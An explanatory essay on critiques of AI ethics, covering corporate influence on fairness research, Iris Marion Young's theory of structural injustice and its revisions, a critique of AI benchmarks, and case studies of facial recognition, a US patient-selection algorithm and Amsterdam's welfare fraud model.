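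*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) describes a case in which a company clearly influenced the research question. Pymetrics sold software that assessed job applicants through tasks similar to IQ tests. It paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit the software and limited what they could examine. Four of the resulting paper's eight authors, including Pymetrics' chief executive, worked for the company. The audit tested whether the software met the American "four-fifths" guideline, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The software met the guideline, FAccT published the paper in 2021, and Pymetrics advertised its product as independently audited.

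It is reasonable to test whether hiring software meets the guideline. The hiring model that shortlisted 450 people from one group of 1,000 and 275 from another would fail, since the second group's rate is only 61% of the first's. But the audit did not cover whether employers should use such software, or how it affects the balance of power between employers and applicants. Young and colleagues doubt that the team would have submitted the paper if the results had contradicted the company's claims. The researchers had disclosed the funding and the audit's limits. The case shows what can happen, but it isn't evidence of what usually happens, because Young and colleagues chose it for its unusually strong conflicts of interest.

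Young and colleagues also point out that Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI had sponsored the conference, along with charitable foundations, and that at least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology companies. Some FAccT participants shared their unease. In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a survey by Laufer and colleagues, one participant said that some questions "are difficult to ask within industrial research". Companies may well influence which questions feel normal at the conference, but they evidently can't keep criticism out, since it published this survey, the article by Young and colleagues and *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* in the same year.

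### Less suspicious explanations

A company may omit structural problems from its guidelines because it can't reform schools or the tax system, not because it has something to hide. But lack of control is a poor explanation for omitting data labellers' pay, energy use or the decision to sell a product, since companies have considerable control over all three.

Customers also influence which problems companies work on. Employers who buy screening software want to reduce their risk of being sued for discrimination, so its makers have a commercial reason to measure discrimination, which may also benefit applicants. But rejected applicants aren't the customers, so the makers have little commercial reason to respond if they object to automated screening itself.

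Some of the similarity between guidelines may come from copying. Hagendorff suggested in 2022 that many echoed earlier ones, so a hundred similar guidelines may represent only a few independent choices. Copying can explain how themes spread, but not why the earliest writers chose them. Metcalf and colleagues describe a related habit among companies, which watch one another's public scandals and try to avoid the same mistakes, but rarely talk about the products they decided not to launch. Other companies can't copy good decisions they never hear about, and outsiders may underestimate how often companies make them.

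The strongest explanation that does not fault companies or researchers is a division of labour. Business ethicists already study working conditions, environmental ethicists study pollution, and companies have separate departments for these issues. On this view, AI ethics is not neglecting these problems, because other specialists are responsible for them.

Hagendorff replied in the same article that applied ethics has no clear borders of this kind. Information ethics overlaps with internet ethics, which overlaps with the ethics of technology, and AI ethics can overlap with business or environmental ethics when a problem has a clear connection to AI. As an example, he said business ethicists had written plenty about gig work in general, but he thought AI ethicists were better placed to discuss the poorly paid data labellers whose work makes many AI systems possible.

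His reply is convincing for data labelling, which exists largely because of AI, but less so for carbon emissions, where an expert on energy policy may know more than an AI ethicist. It also matters whether anyone else is addressing the problem. If a company's code for suppliers guarantees decent pay for labellers, leaving the subject out of its AI principles does no harm. Otherwise, neither document protects the labellers.

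The division-of-labour explanation does not easily account for privacy, which most AI guidelines include even though it has its own laws, lawyers and specialists, and departments at many companies. If writers left out labour because other people were handling it, they should have left out privacy for the same reason. They may have thought privacy was more closely connected to AI, but AI systems depend on people who label data as well as on personal data.

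Guidelines rarely mention energy use, although it is a tractable problem, so tractability is not the only reason some problems get more attention. Commercial interest is not the only reason either, because civil-society organisations also emphasise fairness. According to the interviews, a lack of authority held ethics staff back more than a lack of expertise did.

Other causes are much harder to separate. A computer scientist who studies fairness metrics has usually trained in mathematics, needs to publish, may have received money from Google and may sincerely believe that discrimination is the most urgent problem in AI. Any of these would lead to the same paper. Similarly, a company may publish fairness principles after a scandal out of concern for the victims, its reputation or both. The studies therefore support the modest claim that tractability and self-interest make some problems easier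 to pursue, but nobody has shown that importance played no part in the selection.

### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Some critics accuse companies of ethics washing, which means using ethical language or ethics bodies to improve their image or avoid regulation without changing their conduct. Some evidence supports this. At ethics events in Silicon Valley, Metcalf and colleagues regularly heard people defend self-regulation as a way to prevent government regulation, and one engineer told them that sometimes "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Abdalla and Abdalla report that the human rights organisation Access Now left the Partnership on AI after finding no sign that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes.

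Ali and colleagues consider ethics washing too simple an explanation. Many of the ethics staff they interviewed cared deeply about the work and sometimes succeeded, usually by finding a sympathetic product team. Ali and colleagues prefer "decoupling", a term from research on organisations for a gap between what an organisation announces and what it does or achieves. Such a gap can open without any plan to deceive, as when executives approve an ethics team in good faith and then set launch dates that leave it no time to work.

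Ethics washing also does not explain the preference for technical themes well. A company that cared only about its image would be safest making promises that nobody could check, such as a commitment to benefit humanity. A fairness metric is riskier, because an outsider with the data can show that the company failed to meet it. The Pymetrics case is an exception, because the company had chosen the test and controlled access to the software. The common good, a much vaguer theme, is also popular in guidelines, and its popularity fits the accusation of ethics washing better than that of fairness does.

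The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in 2020 against the opposite mistake, "ethics bashing", which means dismissing moral reasoning because companies misuse the language of ethics, or reducing ethics to corporate boards and codes. Someone can accept her warning and still support closing a powerless ethics board, because moral reasoning doesn't depend on such boards.

Knowing who paid for an argument is a reason to check it carefully, but it does not show that the argument is false. Someone who distrusts the Pymetrics audit because of its funding still has to decide whether the four-fifths guideline is a good standard of fairness, and why. Critics who say that data labellers deserve better pay, or that the police should not use facial recognition even if it is accurate, are also making moral claims that they will have to defend.

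## What structural injustice is

Philosophers writing about AI mostly take the idea of structural injustice from Iris Marion Young, who used it to explain how people can suffer injustice when nobody has treated them badly. Her main examples were housing and clothing factories. Later philosophers have revised her account, particularly on whether powerful organisations deserve blame, and these revisions largely determine what the account implies for AI companies.

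### Sandy's search for a flat

*Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) tells the story of Sandy, an imaginary single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping centre. A developer buys her building in the city centre and plans to turn it into flats for sale. At first Sandy sees this as an opportunity, because the building is falling apart and she spends more than three hours a day on buses. But the few flats to rent near her work cost too much, and the ones she can afford are mostly on the other side of the city. The waiting list for a housing subsidy is about two years long.

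After two months Sandy settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work and puts her savings into a car. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, which is usual there. She no longer has the money, and she and her children may soon be homeless.

Nobody in the story wrongs Sandy, and the agent who shows her flats goes out of his way to help. She has a steady job and makes no foolish decisions. Young also denies that Sandy's situation is just bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because a shortage of decent cheap housing is predictable in a city with a healthy market economy and little non-profit building.

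Several things together cause the shortage. People's positions, such as tenant, landlord or planning official, give them very different options. Law and custom set the rules, including the owner's right to sell and the usual deposit. Past decisions have left physical traces, such as the roads and railway lines that determine how long Sandy's journey takes. Ordinary preferences also add up to results that nobody wanted. If many families believe that suburbs are more comfortable than city centres, those who can afford to will move out. The suburbs then gain better schools and shops while some city neighbourhoods lose money and residents, which makes the belief more accurate. Sandy shares the belief, but she can't afford to live in the suburbs.

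According to *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005), structural injustice exists when institutions and people's actions together put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power over them or plentiful resources. Limits on people's options do not alone make a structure unjust, because every structure limits someone's options. Sandy's case qualifies because tenants like her repeatedly face the threat of domination or deprivation, while owners and better-off buyers benefit from the same market.

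### Blame and shared responsibility

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm if that person caused it voluntarily and with adequate knowledge. They can then blame or punish that person, or demand compensation. Young calls this the liability model and wants to keep it for landlords who discriminate and banks that refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods. But it does not work for a general housing shortage. Well-off people who buy converted flats in the city centre help to displace tenants, but nobody can trace Sandy's eviction to any one buyer's decision.

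Young proposes that in such cases, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a political responsibility to change it, including people who have done nothing blameworthy. A court might ask whether Sandy's new landlord departed from normal practice by demanding three months' rent, whereas Young wants people to ask whether the normal practice is acceptable. People also have to act together, because hardly anyone can change a housing market alone.

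The clothing industry shows why punishing individuals isn't enough. Researchers cited by Young found that one American retailer, J.C. Penney, had contracts with over 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries. Workers at the far end of such supply chains often received less than 6% of the retail price. A factory owner who breaks labour law deserves punishment, but he may be close to bankruptcy and under pressure from exporters, who are under pressure from the big brands. If the authorities close his factory, others are likely to open elsewhere. Young therefore assigns some responsibility to the brands and their customers, and some to the workers, who have the strongest interest in change and know the conditions best. She adds that they may need outside support to organise safely.

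One objection is that this makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. Young replied that people should give priority to the worst injustices and consider their own connection, power, privilege and interest. A home buyer is connected to Sandy's situation through the housing market. Planning officials have more power over that market than the buyer does. A rich buyer is privileged and can adapt to reforms without hardship. Sandy has the greatest interest in reform. These considerations help people decide where to start, but they don't settle how much any one person has to do.

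Another objection is that sharing responsibility so widely excuses the powerful. Jugov (2025), in *What is Structural Injustice?*, a review of a book of essays, describes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's argument that governments and elites have less incentive to act in future if they get a "free pass" for what they failed to do in the past. Young avoided blame for a practical reason. Reformers need people's cooperation, and people who feel accused tend to defend themselves or accuse someone else. That may be true of shoppers, but large companies often respond to pressure because they fear for their reputations.

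Catherine Lu, a contributor to the book, gives the best reply available within Young's own theory. She points out that Young allowed people to criticise those who fail to carry out their political responsibility. On this reading, a clothing brand is not guilty merely because sweatshops exist, but it can be criticised if it has known about them for ten years and done nothing.

David Estlund objects from the opposite direction. He doubts that Sandy has suffered an injustice at all if nobody is at fault, because he thinks a grievance needs a culprit. Jugov answers that racist or sexist structures would be unjust even if every individual carefully avoided taking advantage of them. Someone who shares Estlund's view of grievances may not be persuaded, but can still agree that human decisions cause Sandy's situation and that other decisions could prevent it. That is most of what Young needs in order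 to ask people to act.

### What powerful agents could change

Maeve McKeown thinks Young was too quick to call such cases blameless. She argues in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice* that some people and organisations are far more able than others to change a structure. She compares a landlord to a teacher. The teacher's grades give her power over students only because parents, universities and employers take grades seriously. The landlord's power similarly depends on courts that order evictions and police who carry them out, and those institutions could change the terms of that power.

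McKeown's evidence comes from Matthew Desmond's research on eviction in the United States. In housing courts there, 90% of landlords have lawyers, compared with 10% of tenants. A programme that gave families in the South Bronx legal aid between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of cases. Since governments know about the problem and have remedies, McKeown does not accept that homelessness like Sandy's is nobody's fault. She distinguishes three types of structural injustice.

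| Type | Outcome | Powerful agents | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Unintended and unforeseeable | None could remedy it | Possibly climate change |
| Avoidable | Foreseeable, though perhaps unintended | Could remedy it but fail to | Housing deprivation |
| Deliberate | Intended | Could remedy it but maintain it because they benefit | Sweatshop labour |

Agents who could remedy an injustice but do not, or who work to preserve it, bear moral responsibility and may deserve blame. McKeown accuses multinational clothing companies of preserving sweatshops by lobbying governments, setting their own industry standards and adopting lax codes of conduct. This is a stronger answer to Nussbaum than Lu's, because it identifies which agents are morally responsible.

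The categories are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Scientists have foreseen climate change for decades, so it does not meet McKeown's definition of a pure injustice. Her scheme also has no category for an injustice that everyone foresees but no existing agent can remedy. She doubts that pure cases exist. It is also unclear what counts as being able to remedy an injustice. McKeown says that landlords could charge less, but also that one person's action makes no difference to the structure of the housing market. A landlord can charge his own tenants less, but only a government or a large group of landlords could change the market. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, adds that McKeown leaves "injustice" undefined and says too little about intention. A company that lobbies against a minimum wage may want its workers to be poor, or it may want low costs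 and accept their poverty as a side effect. Whether the injustice is deliberate could depend on which of these is true.

Even so, McKeown's distinctions are useful for judging companies, because they replace a vague charge of complicity with questions about what a company knew, what it could have changed and what it did to prevent change. Unequal schooling may be avoidable because governments can reform schools, but the maker of the hiring model can't. If the model ranked applicants by the school they attended, and the company knew the effect, it could stop ranking them that way. If it also lobbied against a law requiring employers to publish their shortlisting rates, because the figures would hurt sales, its conduct would come close to the deliberate type.

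The same questions apply to the issues that company guidelines omit. Low pay for data labellers looks avoidable when an AI company sets the contract price. A small company could argue that competitors would undercut it if it paid more, but this excuse is weaker for a company that buys enough labelling to influence what the whole industry pays.

### Five faces of oppression

Young's earlier work, *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), supplies some of the content that Bufacchi finds missing. She distinguished domination, which excludes people from decisions that govern them, from oppression, which prevents them from developing and expressing their abilities. Oppression has five "faces", and a group may experience several at once:

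- **Exploitation:** one group's work systematically benefits another group.
- **Marginalisation:** the economy cannot or will not use some people, who lose the chance to take part in useful activity.
- **Powerlessness:** people take orders and have little authority over their own work or standing outside it.
- **Cultural imperialism:** a dominant group's experience becomes the norm, and other people seem deviant or go unnoticed.
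- **Violence:** members of a group live with the threat of attack because of who they are.

The list makes claims of structural injustice easier to test. A critic who says that data labellers are exploited has to show who gains from their work and on what terms. Calling them powerless requires separate evidence that they have no say over how they work, since either claim could be true without the other.

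### AI in an unjust society

Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, define AI bias as structural injustice that exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. Engineers therefore cannot find this bias by examining the algorithm alone.

Their main example is medicine, where inequality can enter before anyone writes code. In the United States, research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much money per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. Developers also need digital records, which poorer countries often lack. Most of the data for training medical AI comes from California, Massachusetts and New York, and a major database for diagnosing skin cancer contains mostly images of light skin. A rich hospital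 may use the finished system to assist its doctors, while a poor one may rely on it because it has too few doctors. A system that was equally accurate for every group would pass a fairness test in both hospitals, but only patients in the rich one would have a doctor to catch its mistakes.

Most of this evidence shows that funding, data and access are unequal. It does not measure whether AI has widened the gap in people's health, and Lin and Chen's definition requires a wider gap. A diagnostic tool that works less well on dark skin might still help dark-skinned patients who would otherwise see no specialist. The studies show several ways AI could make inequality worse, but the net effect has to be measured case by case.

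Lin and Chen do not reject technical work. They praise a study by Pierson and colleagues of pain from knee osteoarthritis. In the United States, poorer patients and people of color report this pain more often than doctors' readings of their X-rays would predict. Pierson's team trained a model to predict patients' own reports of pain instead of doctors' judgements. The model's predictions explained much more of the difference between groups, which suggests that the X-rays showed physical causes that the standard guidelines, based mostly on white British patients, had missed. The team made a better technical choice because it thought about which patients' pain doctors had overlooked.

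#### Is this different from distributive justice?

In 1971, before Young, John Rawls set out a theory of how the institutions in society's "basic structure" should distribute rights, duties and advantages. McKeown, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, describes both Rawls and Young as taking a structuralist view. Sandy's problem also fits a distributive theory well, since a fairer share of housing would solve it.

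The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) that fairness metrics, which mostly draw on ideals of distributive justice, leave out structural injustice. She based her argument on feminist political philosophy, especially Young's work. Lin and Chen give the example of a comprehensive health-tracking app that had no function for recording menstruation. They say the omission treated women's health as unimportant, even though it did not deprive anyone of a job or a loan. They also ask who takes part in decisions about AI, a question that distributing its benefits fairly would not settle.

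A defender of Rawls could reply that women received a less useful product, and that respect and a say in decisions are also goods a society can distribute. Young's answer in 1990 was that power is a relationship between people, not something they can hold in shares. The dispute is partly about words, and someone with a broad enough distributive theory would probably condemn most of what Young condemns. Rawls and Young differ more on who has to act. Rawls's principles apply mainly to institutions, whereas Young also asks what individuals and companies should do when institutions have failed.

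#### Can "structure" explain anything at all?

In *AI and Structural Injustice*, written for a handbook on AI governance, Himmelreich and Lim recommend that the field use the concept of structural injustice. They think it is more useful than a list of values, because principles that everyone can accept are often too uninformative to guide action, and more useful than counting harms and benefits, which can miss small disadvantages that accumulate. In their view, justice requires people who exercise power to be able to justify it to those subject to it.

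Himmelreich and Lim acknowledge that sceptics regard structural explanations as "causally free-flowing conjectures". Their main example, an American algorithm for finding patients who needed extra care, shows why. The algorithm predicted medical costs and used them as a proxy for illness. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Himmelreich and Lim suggest that the lower spending could be explained by doctors' stereotypes, distance from hospitals, distrust of medicine, income, ideas about masculinity, religion and several other factors. If all of these count as structure, it is hard to think of a cause that would not.

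The best reply to this objection is that "structure" is a heading for a set of explanations, not an explanation itself. Researchers can test each one separately, and some fail. For example, many people attribute Black Americans' distrust of medicine to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Himmelreich and Lim reject this as a direct explanation because too few Black Americans know about the study. Researchers can also measure distance from a hospital, and could test its effect by opening a clinic nearby and seeing whether spending changes. The objection therefore applies only to critics who blame "structures" without naming a mechanism and checking it.

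#### Can a developer answer for a whole society?

Lin and Chen hold nearly everyone responsible for AI bias, from chief executives and engineers to governments and ordinary users. A developer may reasonably object that she did not create racism or poverty and cannot end either. Himmelreich and Lim respond by distinguishing being to blame from having a duty to act. Someone who accidentally spills water on another person's laptop is not to blame but should still pay for the repair.

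The comparison supports responsibility without blame, but it does not fully answer the developer. In the case of the spilled water, everyone knows who spilled it, which laptop it damaged and what the repair costs. In structural injustice, nobody can trace the damage this way, and repair may take decades.

It makes more sense to hold the developer responsible for a contribution that fits her position. Lin and Chen recommend that developers examine the social setting before choosing a problem, involve marginalised groups in the choice, check what their data represents and monitor the system's effects after release. An engineer working on the hiring model could report the gap between its two shortlists and ask whether it comes from skills the job requires, but she is not responsible for rebuilding the schools. Ethics staff often lack the authority to delay a product, so by Young's standard of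 power, more of the responsibility belongs to the executives who set the launch date.

### AI benchmarks as a test case

*The Benchmark Trap*, by Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft (August 2026), applies the whole theory to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. A benchmark combines a set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring, and public leaderboards rank the results. Branford and Kraft argue that high scores bring prestige, citations and trust, and that a few well-funded companies increasingly collect these rewards. In their view, the system subjects smaller laboratories, marginalised researchers and marginalised users to four of Young's five faces of oppression, and they mention the fifth, violence, only as an indirect effect. Their evidence is much better for some of the faces than for others.

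The evidence is strongest for cultural imperialism. An earlier study by Kraft and two colleagues examined 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several contained too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular benchmarks. Researchers also widely adopted one tool, Perspective API, as the standard for judging whether a model's language is toxic, despite its known biases. In both cases a particular group's view became the general measure, much as Young describes. It is less certain that benchmarks caused models to neglect other regions. Branford and Kraft plausibly argue that developers won't pay for data that doesn't raise their scores, but text from the web has similar gaps and could produce the same neglect without benchmarks.

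The claim that benchmarks marginalise people is better supported for some groups than for others. Benchmarks in English are plainly poor measures of how well a model serves people who speak other languages. To argue that benchmarks also marginalise researchers, Branford and Kraft rely mostly on other scholars' arguments that leaderboards reward access to computing power and that work on less widely spoken languages gets little recognition. They give no figures on researchers who lost funding or left the field. Benchmarks might even help some outsiders, since an unknown team can use a good score to show that its model works. Comparing careers in areas of AI with and without dominant leaderboards would help show which effect is larger.

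The best evidence of exploitation concerns the people who write and label test questions, many of whom have low, unstable pay and suffer psychological distress. But workers who label training data face the same conditions, so the market for data work is probably more to blame than benchmarks. Branford and Kraft also say that researchers are exploited, because rich companies turn their work on improving scores into products. The companies may well gain more, but the researchers gain publications and jobs, and the paper does not measure how the benefits are divided.

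Two scandals in the paper are easier to establish. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and advertised its o3 model's score on it. OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, kept the funding secret until the release, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the questions. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the company's Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit". These incidents are evidence that companies competed unfairly and misled the public, not that they exploited anyone in Young's sense. The liability model can handle them because they are ordinary wrongs by identifiable companies.

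Powerlessness fits least well. Young meant people who take orders and lack the standing of professionals, which describes data labellers who have to follow a client's strict instructions. Branford and Kraft concede that AI researchers look like professionals, but argue that researchers also work under rules they did not set. Most professionals do too, and researchers can at least criticise the rules in print. The argument is stronger for the public, because a user reading a leaderboard cannot tell whether its benchmarks are sound. A review of 445 language-model benchmarks found that more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave none, and nearly half came with no reported evidence or argument that they measured it. People cannot test medicines themselves either, but regulators do it for them, so the remedy may be independent checking rather than wider participation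 in designing tests.

Branford and Kraft classify benchmarking as an avoidable structural injustice. No one designed the system to do harm and most researchers mean well, which resembles McKeown's pure type. But critics have documented the faults for years, and large companies have the resources to change their practice. The point about foresight is convincing, but the one about capacity is only partly so, because a company that stopped publishing scores might lose attention to its rivals, and Branford and Kraft admit that no better alternative exists yet. Still, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, after finding signs that leading models had been trained on its problems. A company can also disclose who paid for a test or pay its question writers properly without waiting for anyone else.

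Branford and Kraft welcome more accurate benchmarks, which would be a technical fix, but warn that they would still leave the companies that build AI with too much influence over how everyone judges it. How serious that injustice is depends on who suffers from it. A researcher who has to chase a leaderboard has less freedom than she should, but she doesn't face losing her home, as Sandy does. Patients are closer to Sandy's position if their hospital buys a diagnostic model based on a test that included few people like them. Evidence about such patients would strengthen the argument more than further evidence about academic careers.

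## Four cases of repaired systems and unrepaired conditions

Real systems are a harder test of the critique than guidelines or conference papers, because people can measure what a repair changed and examine what it left alone. Four well-known cases bear on the critics' claims that the problems AI ethics omits are largely structural and that omitting them does harm by making systems look acceptable. Three of the cases involve a model that someone repaired or tried to repair. The other concerns data labellers and content moderators, whose problems do not come from a faulty model.

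### Facial recognition

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. In the two existing test sets they examined, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so they collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The three products labelled between 88% and 94% of the faces correctly. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs but at least 61% of each product's mistakes.

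| Company | Error, all faces (2017) | Error, darker-skinned women (2017) | Error, lighter-skinned men (2017) | Gap between the two groups, 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Poor photographs don't fully explain the difference. The South African pictures were about as sharp as the European ones, and *Gender Shades* found that every mistake Microsoft's software made on them involved a darker-skinned woman.

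The companies received the results in December 2017 and were publicly named two months later. All three soon released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and found that the companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error fell too, so the companies had not sacrificed overall accuracy for fairness. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

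Public embarrassment probably helped, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The companies may also have tuned their products to this kind of photograph. A company's choice of measure can also make its results look better. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the auditors measured 17%. IBM had counted only the cases in which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99%.

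The repair also covered only the task of guessing someone's gender, whereas the police usually want to identify the person. NIST, the US standards agency, tested 189 algorithms for checking whether two photographs show the same person. It found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

#### Accuracy for whom?

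Hassein (2017) objected to this kind of repair in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, before the audit came out. Hassein, a programmer who wants to abolish the police, sympathised with efforts to remove bias from software but was mainly concerned with who would use it. Half of American adults were already in a facial recognition database that law enforcement could search, and police in Baltimore had used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. If the police are the main users, he argued, Black people may gain a temporary advantage from software that can't recognise them. Nelson's warning about inclusion in surveillance, which Greene and colleagues quote, is similar.

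Hassein's argument holds when software finds no match, because the face stays hidden, but it fails when software finds the wrong match, which can lead the police to an innocent person's home. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a security camera image. More accurate software would have helped Williams, but not a protester in Baltimore whom the software identified correctly.

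Repairing the software also created problems, because it required more images of faces. IBM built a more diverse dataset from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr with no idea how the images would be used. The AI Now Institute recounts that Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta were offered five-dollar Starbucks gift cards for scans of their faces. Some of the people the police already watched most closely were therefore supplying the data for better surveillance.

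Campaigners used the *Gender Shades* figures to question whether some facial recognition systems should exist, which counts against the critics' fear that measuring bias makes people stop asking that question. Civil rights groups cited the figures, as did shareholders who wanted Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the police. In June 2020 IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to American police until there was a federal law. The protests against police racism that month probably explain the timing better than the 2018 audit does.

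Police continued to use facial recognition after these decisions, since many forces buy from other suppliers. The best algorithms now make very few mistakes on clear photographs, but forces also search with blurred images, and they choose how close a match has to be. In December 2025 the British government acknowledged that the software for searching the Police National Database produced more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people at some settings. Police chiefs had raised the threshold for a match, which reduced the disparity, but then lowered it again after forces complained about getting fewer leads. A better algorithm would reduce this trade-off, but police would still choose the threshold.

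Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and suspects in serious crimes. The prohibition applies however accurate the software is, as a rule based on Hassein's objection would.

### Choosing patients for extra care

A technical fix achieved much more in American health care. Hospitals and insurers there use software to choose patients for programmes that provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used tool using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored in the top 3% for its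 programme.

At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, because the algorithm used cost as a proxy for illness. Across the hospital, Black patients cost more on average, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, but they also had more active chronic illnesses, at 1.9 compared with 1.2. Spending per illness was therefore roughly $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for white patients. Black patients also went to the emergency department more often and had fewer outpatient appointments, which is consistent with having trouble getting routine care.

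Some common checks would have missed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so comparing selection rates would have suggested that the software favoured them. Checking whether it predicted costs accurately would not have helped either, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same score were, which they could do only because they had unusual access to the software's inputs and results and to the patients' records.

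They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, Black patients would get 465 instead of 177. White patients would lose 288 places unless the hospital added more, although those who lost out would be healthier than those who replaced them.

In *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary published with the study, Benjamin gives a smaller figure, saying that twice as many Black patients would qualify if the tool predicted illness. The 46.5% describes a selection with no racial gap in health at the cutoff, while the doubling describes the result of a retrained model, which would still make mistakes. In a trial that Obermeyer's team ran with the developer, a version that predicted health as well as cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the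 same scores, by 84%.

All these figures were calculated from past records. They show who would have been selected but don't measure whether anyone became healthier. Even so, it is hard to find a reason not to make the change, because the patients wanted the nurses and appointments. In facial recognition, by contrast, some of the people whom the software failed to recognise did not want it to recognise them. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that he hoped developers would audit their products before using them on patients, and that the study was not meant to discourage AI in health care.

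#### Benjamin's objection

Benjamin, a sociologist, welcomed the study and did not argue against correcting the software. She worried that the "bias" of algorithms would overshadow the discrimination that produced the data. If hospitals and insurers valued Black people more, she wrote, Black patients would not "cost less", and the original tool might have worked for everyone.

Benjamin makes the point with a thought experiment about Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital with cancer in 1951. Lacks was admitted to a segregated ward and died. Benjamin imagines that a modern risk tool assesses her instead. It predicts that her care will cost little because hospitals have spent little on patients like her, so the staff send her home and she still dies, without anyone having to intend harm.

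Benjamin also criticised the study's account of the causes of unequal care, which researchers often attribute partly to Black patients' lack of trust in doctors. She thought the problem was the medical industry's lack of trustworthiness, and that blaming patients' attitudes would lead to the wrong remedy. A hospital that believes the problem is trust might pay for an information campaign, whereas one that believes its staff treat Black patients worse would have to examine its staff. She wanted researchers to move from tools that assess individuals' risk to tools that examine how institutions produce it, so that the public could hold institutions accountable.

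Correcting the target does none of this. A Black patient who falls just below the new cutoff will still, on average, receive less care than an equally ill white patient. But the repair and the underlying condition are less separate than Benjamin's commentary suggests. The programme provides care, so giving more of its places to ill Black patients would increase spending on them and reduce the inequality that distorted the scores. The study also drew attention to unequal spending, because explaining the fix required explaining why cost was a bad measure of need. On the evidence available, this case counts against the claim that technical fixes make people overlook causes.

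### Amsterdam's welfare checks

With the help of an algorithm, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The whole cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam tried to prevent such problems from the start in its own system, Smart Check. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* obtained the model and its results, and reported on them in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

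When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and sends anything suspicious to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and find more of the applications with real errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year.

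The safeguards were extensive. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect, and had it assess 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as their assets and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, age and nationality, along with postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission, academics and the consulting firm Deloitte. It also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they replace people with software.

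#### A fair model that did not stay fair

The city decided that the model would be fair if it wrongly flagged the same share of each group. It chose this measure because a needless investigation can be frightening and delay payments. But Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows, with results for the original model, that the choice of measure mattered.

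| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, though someone who looked only at the people it flagged would have concluded that it was biased against Dutch applicants.

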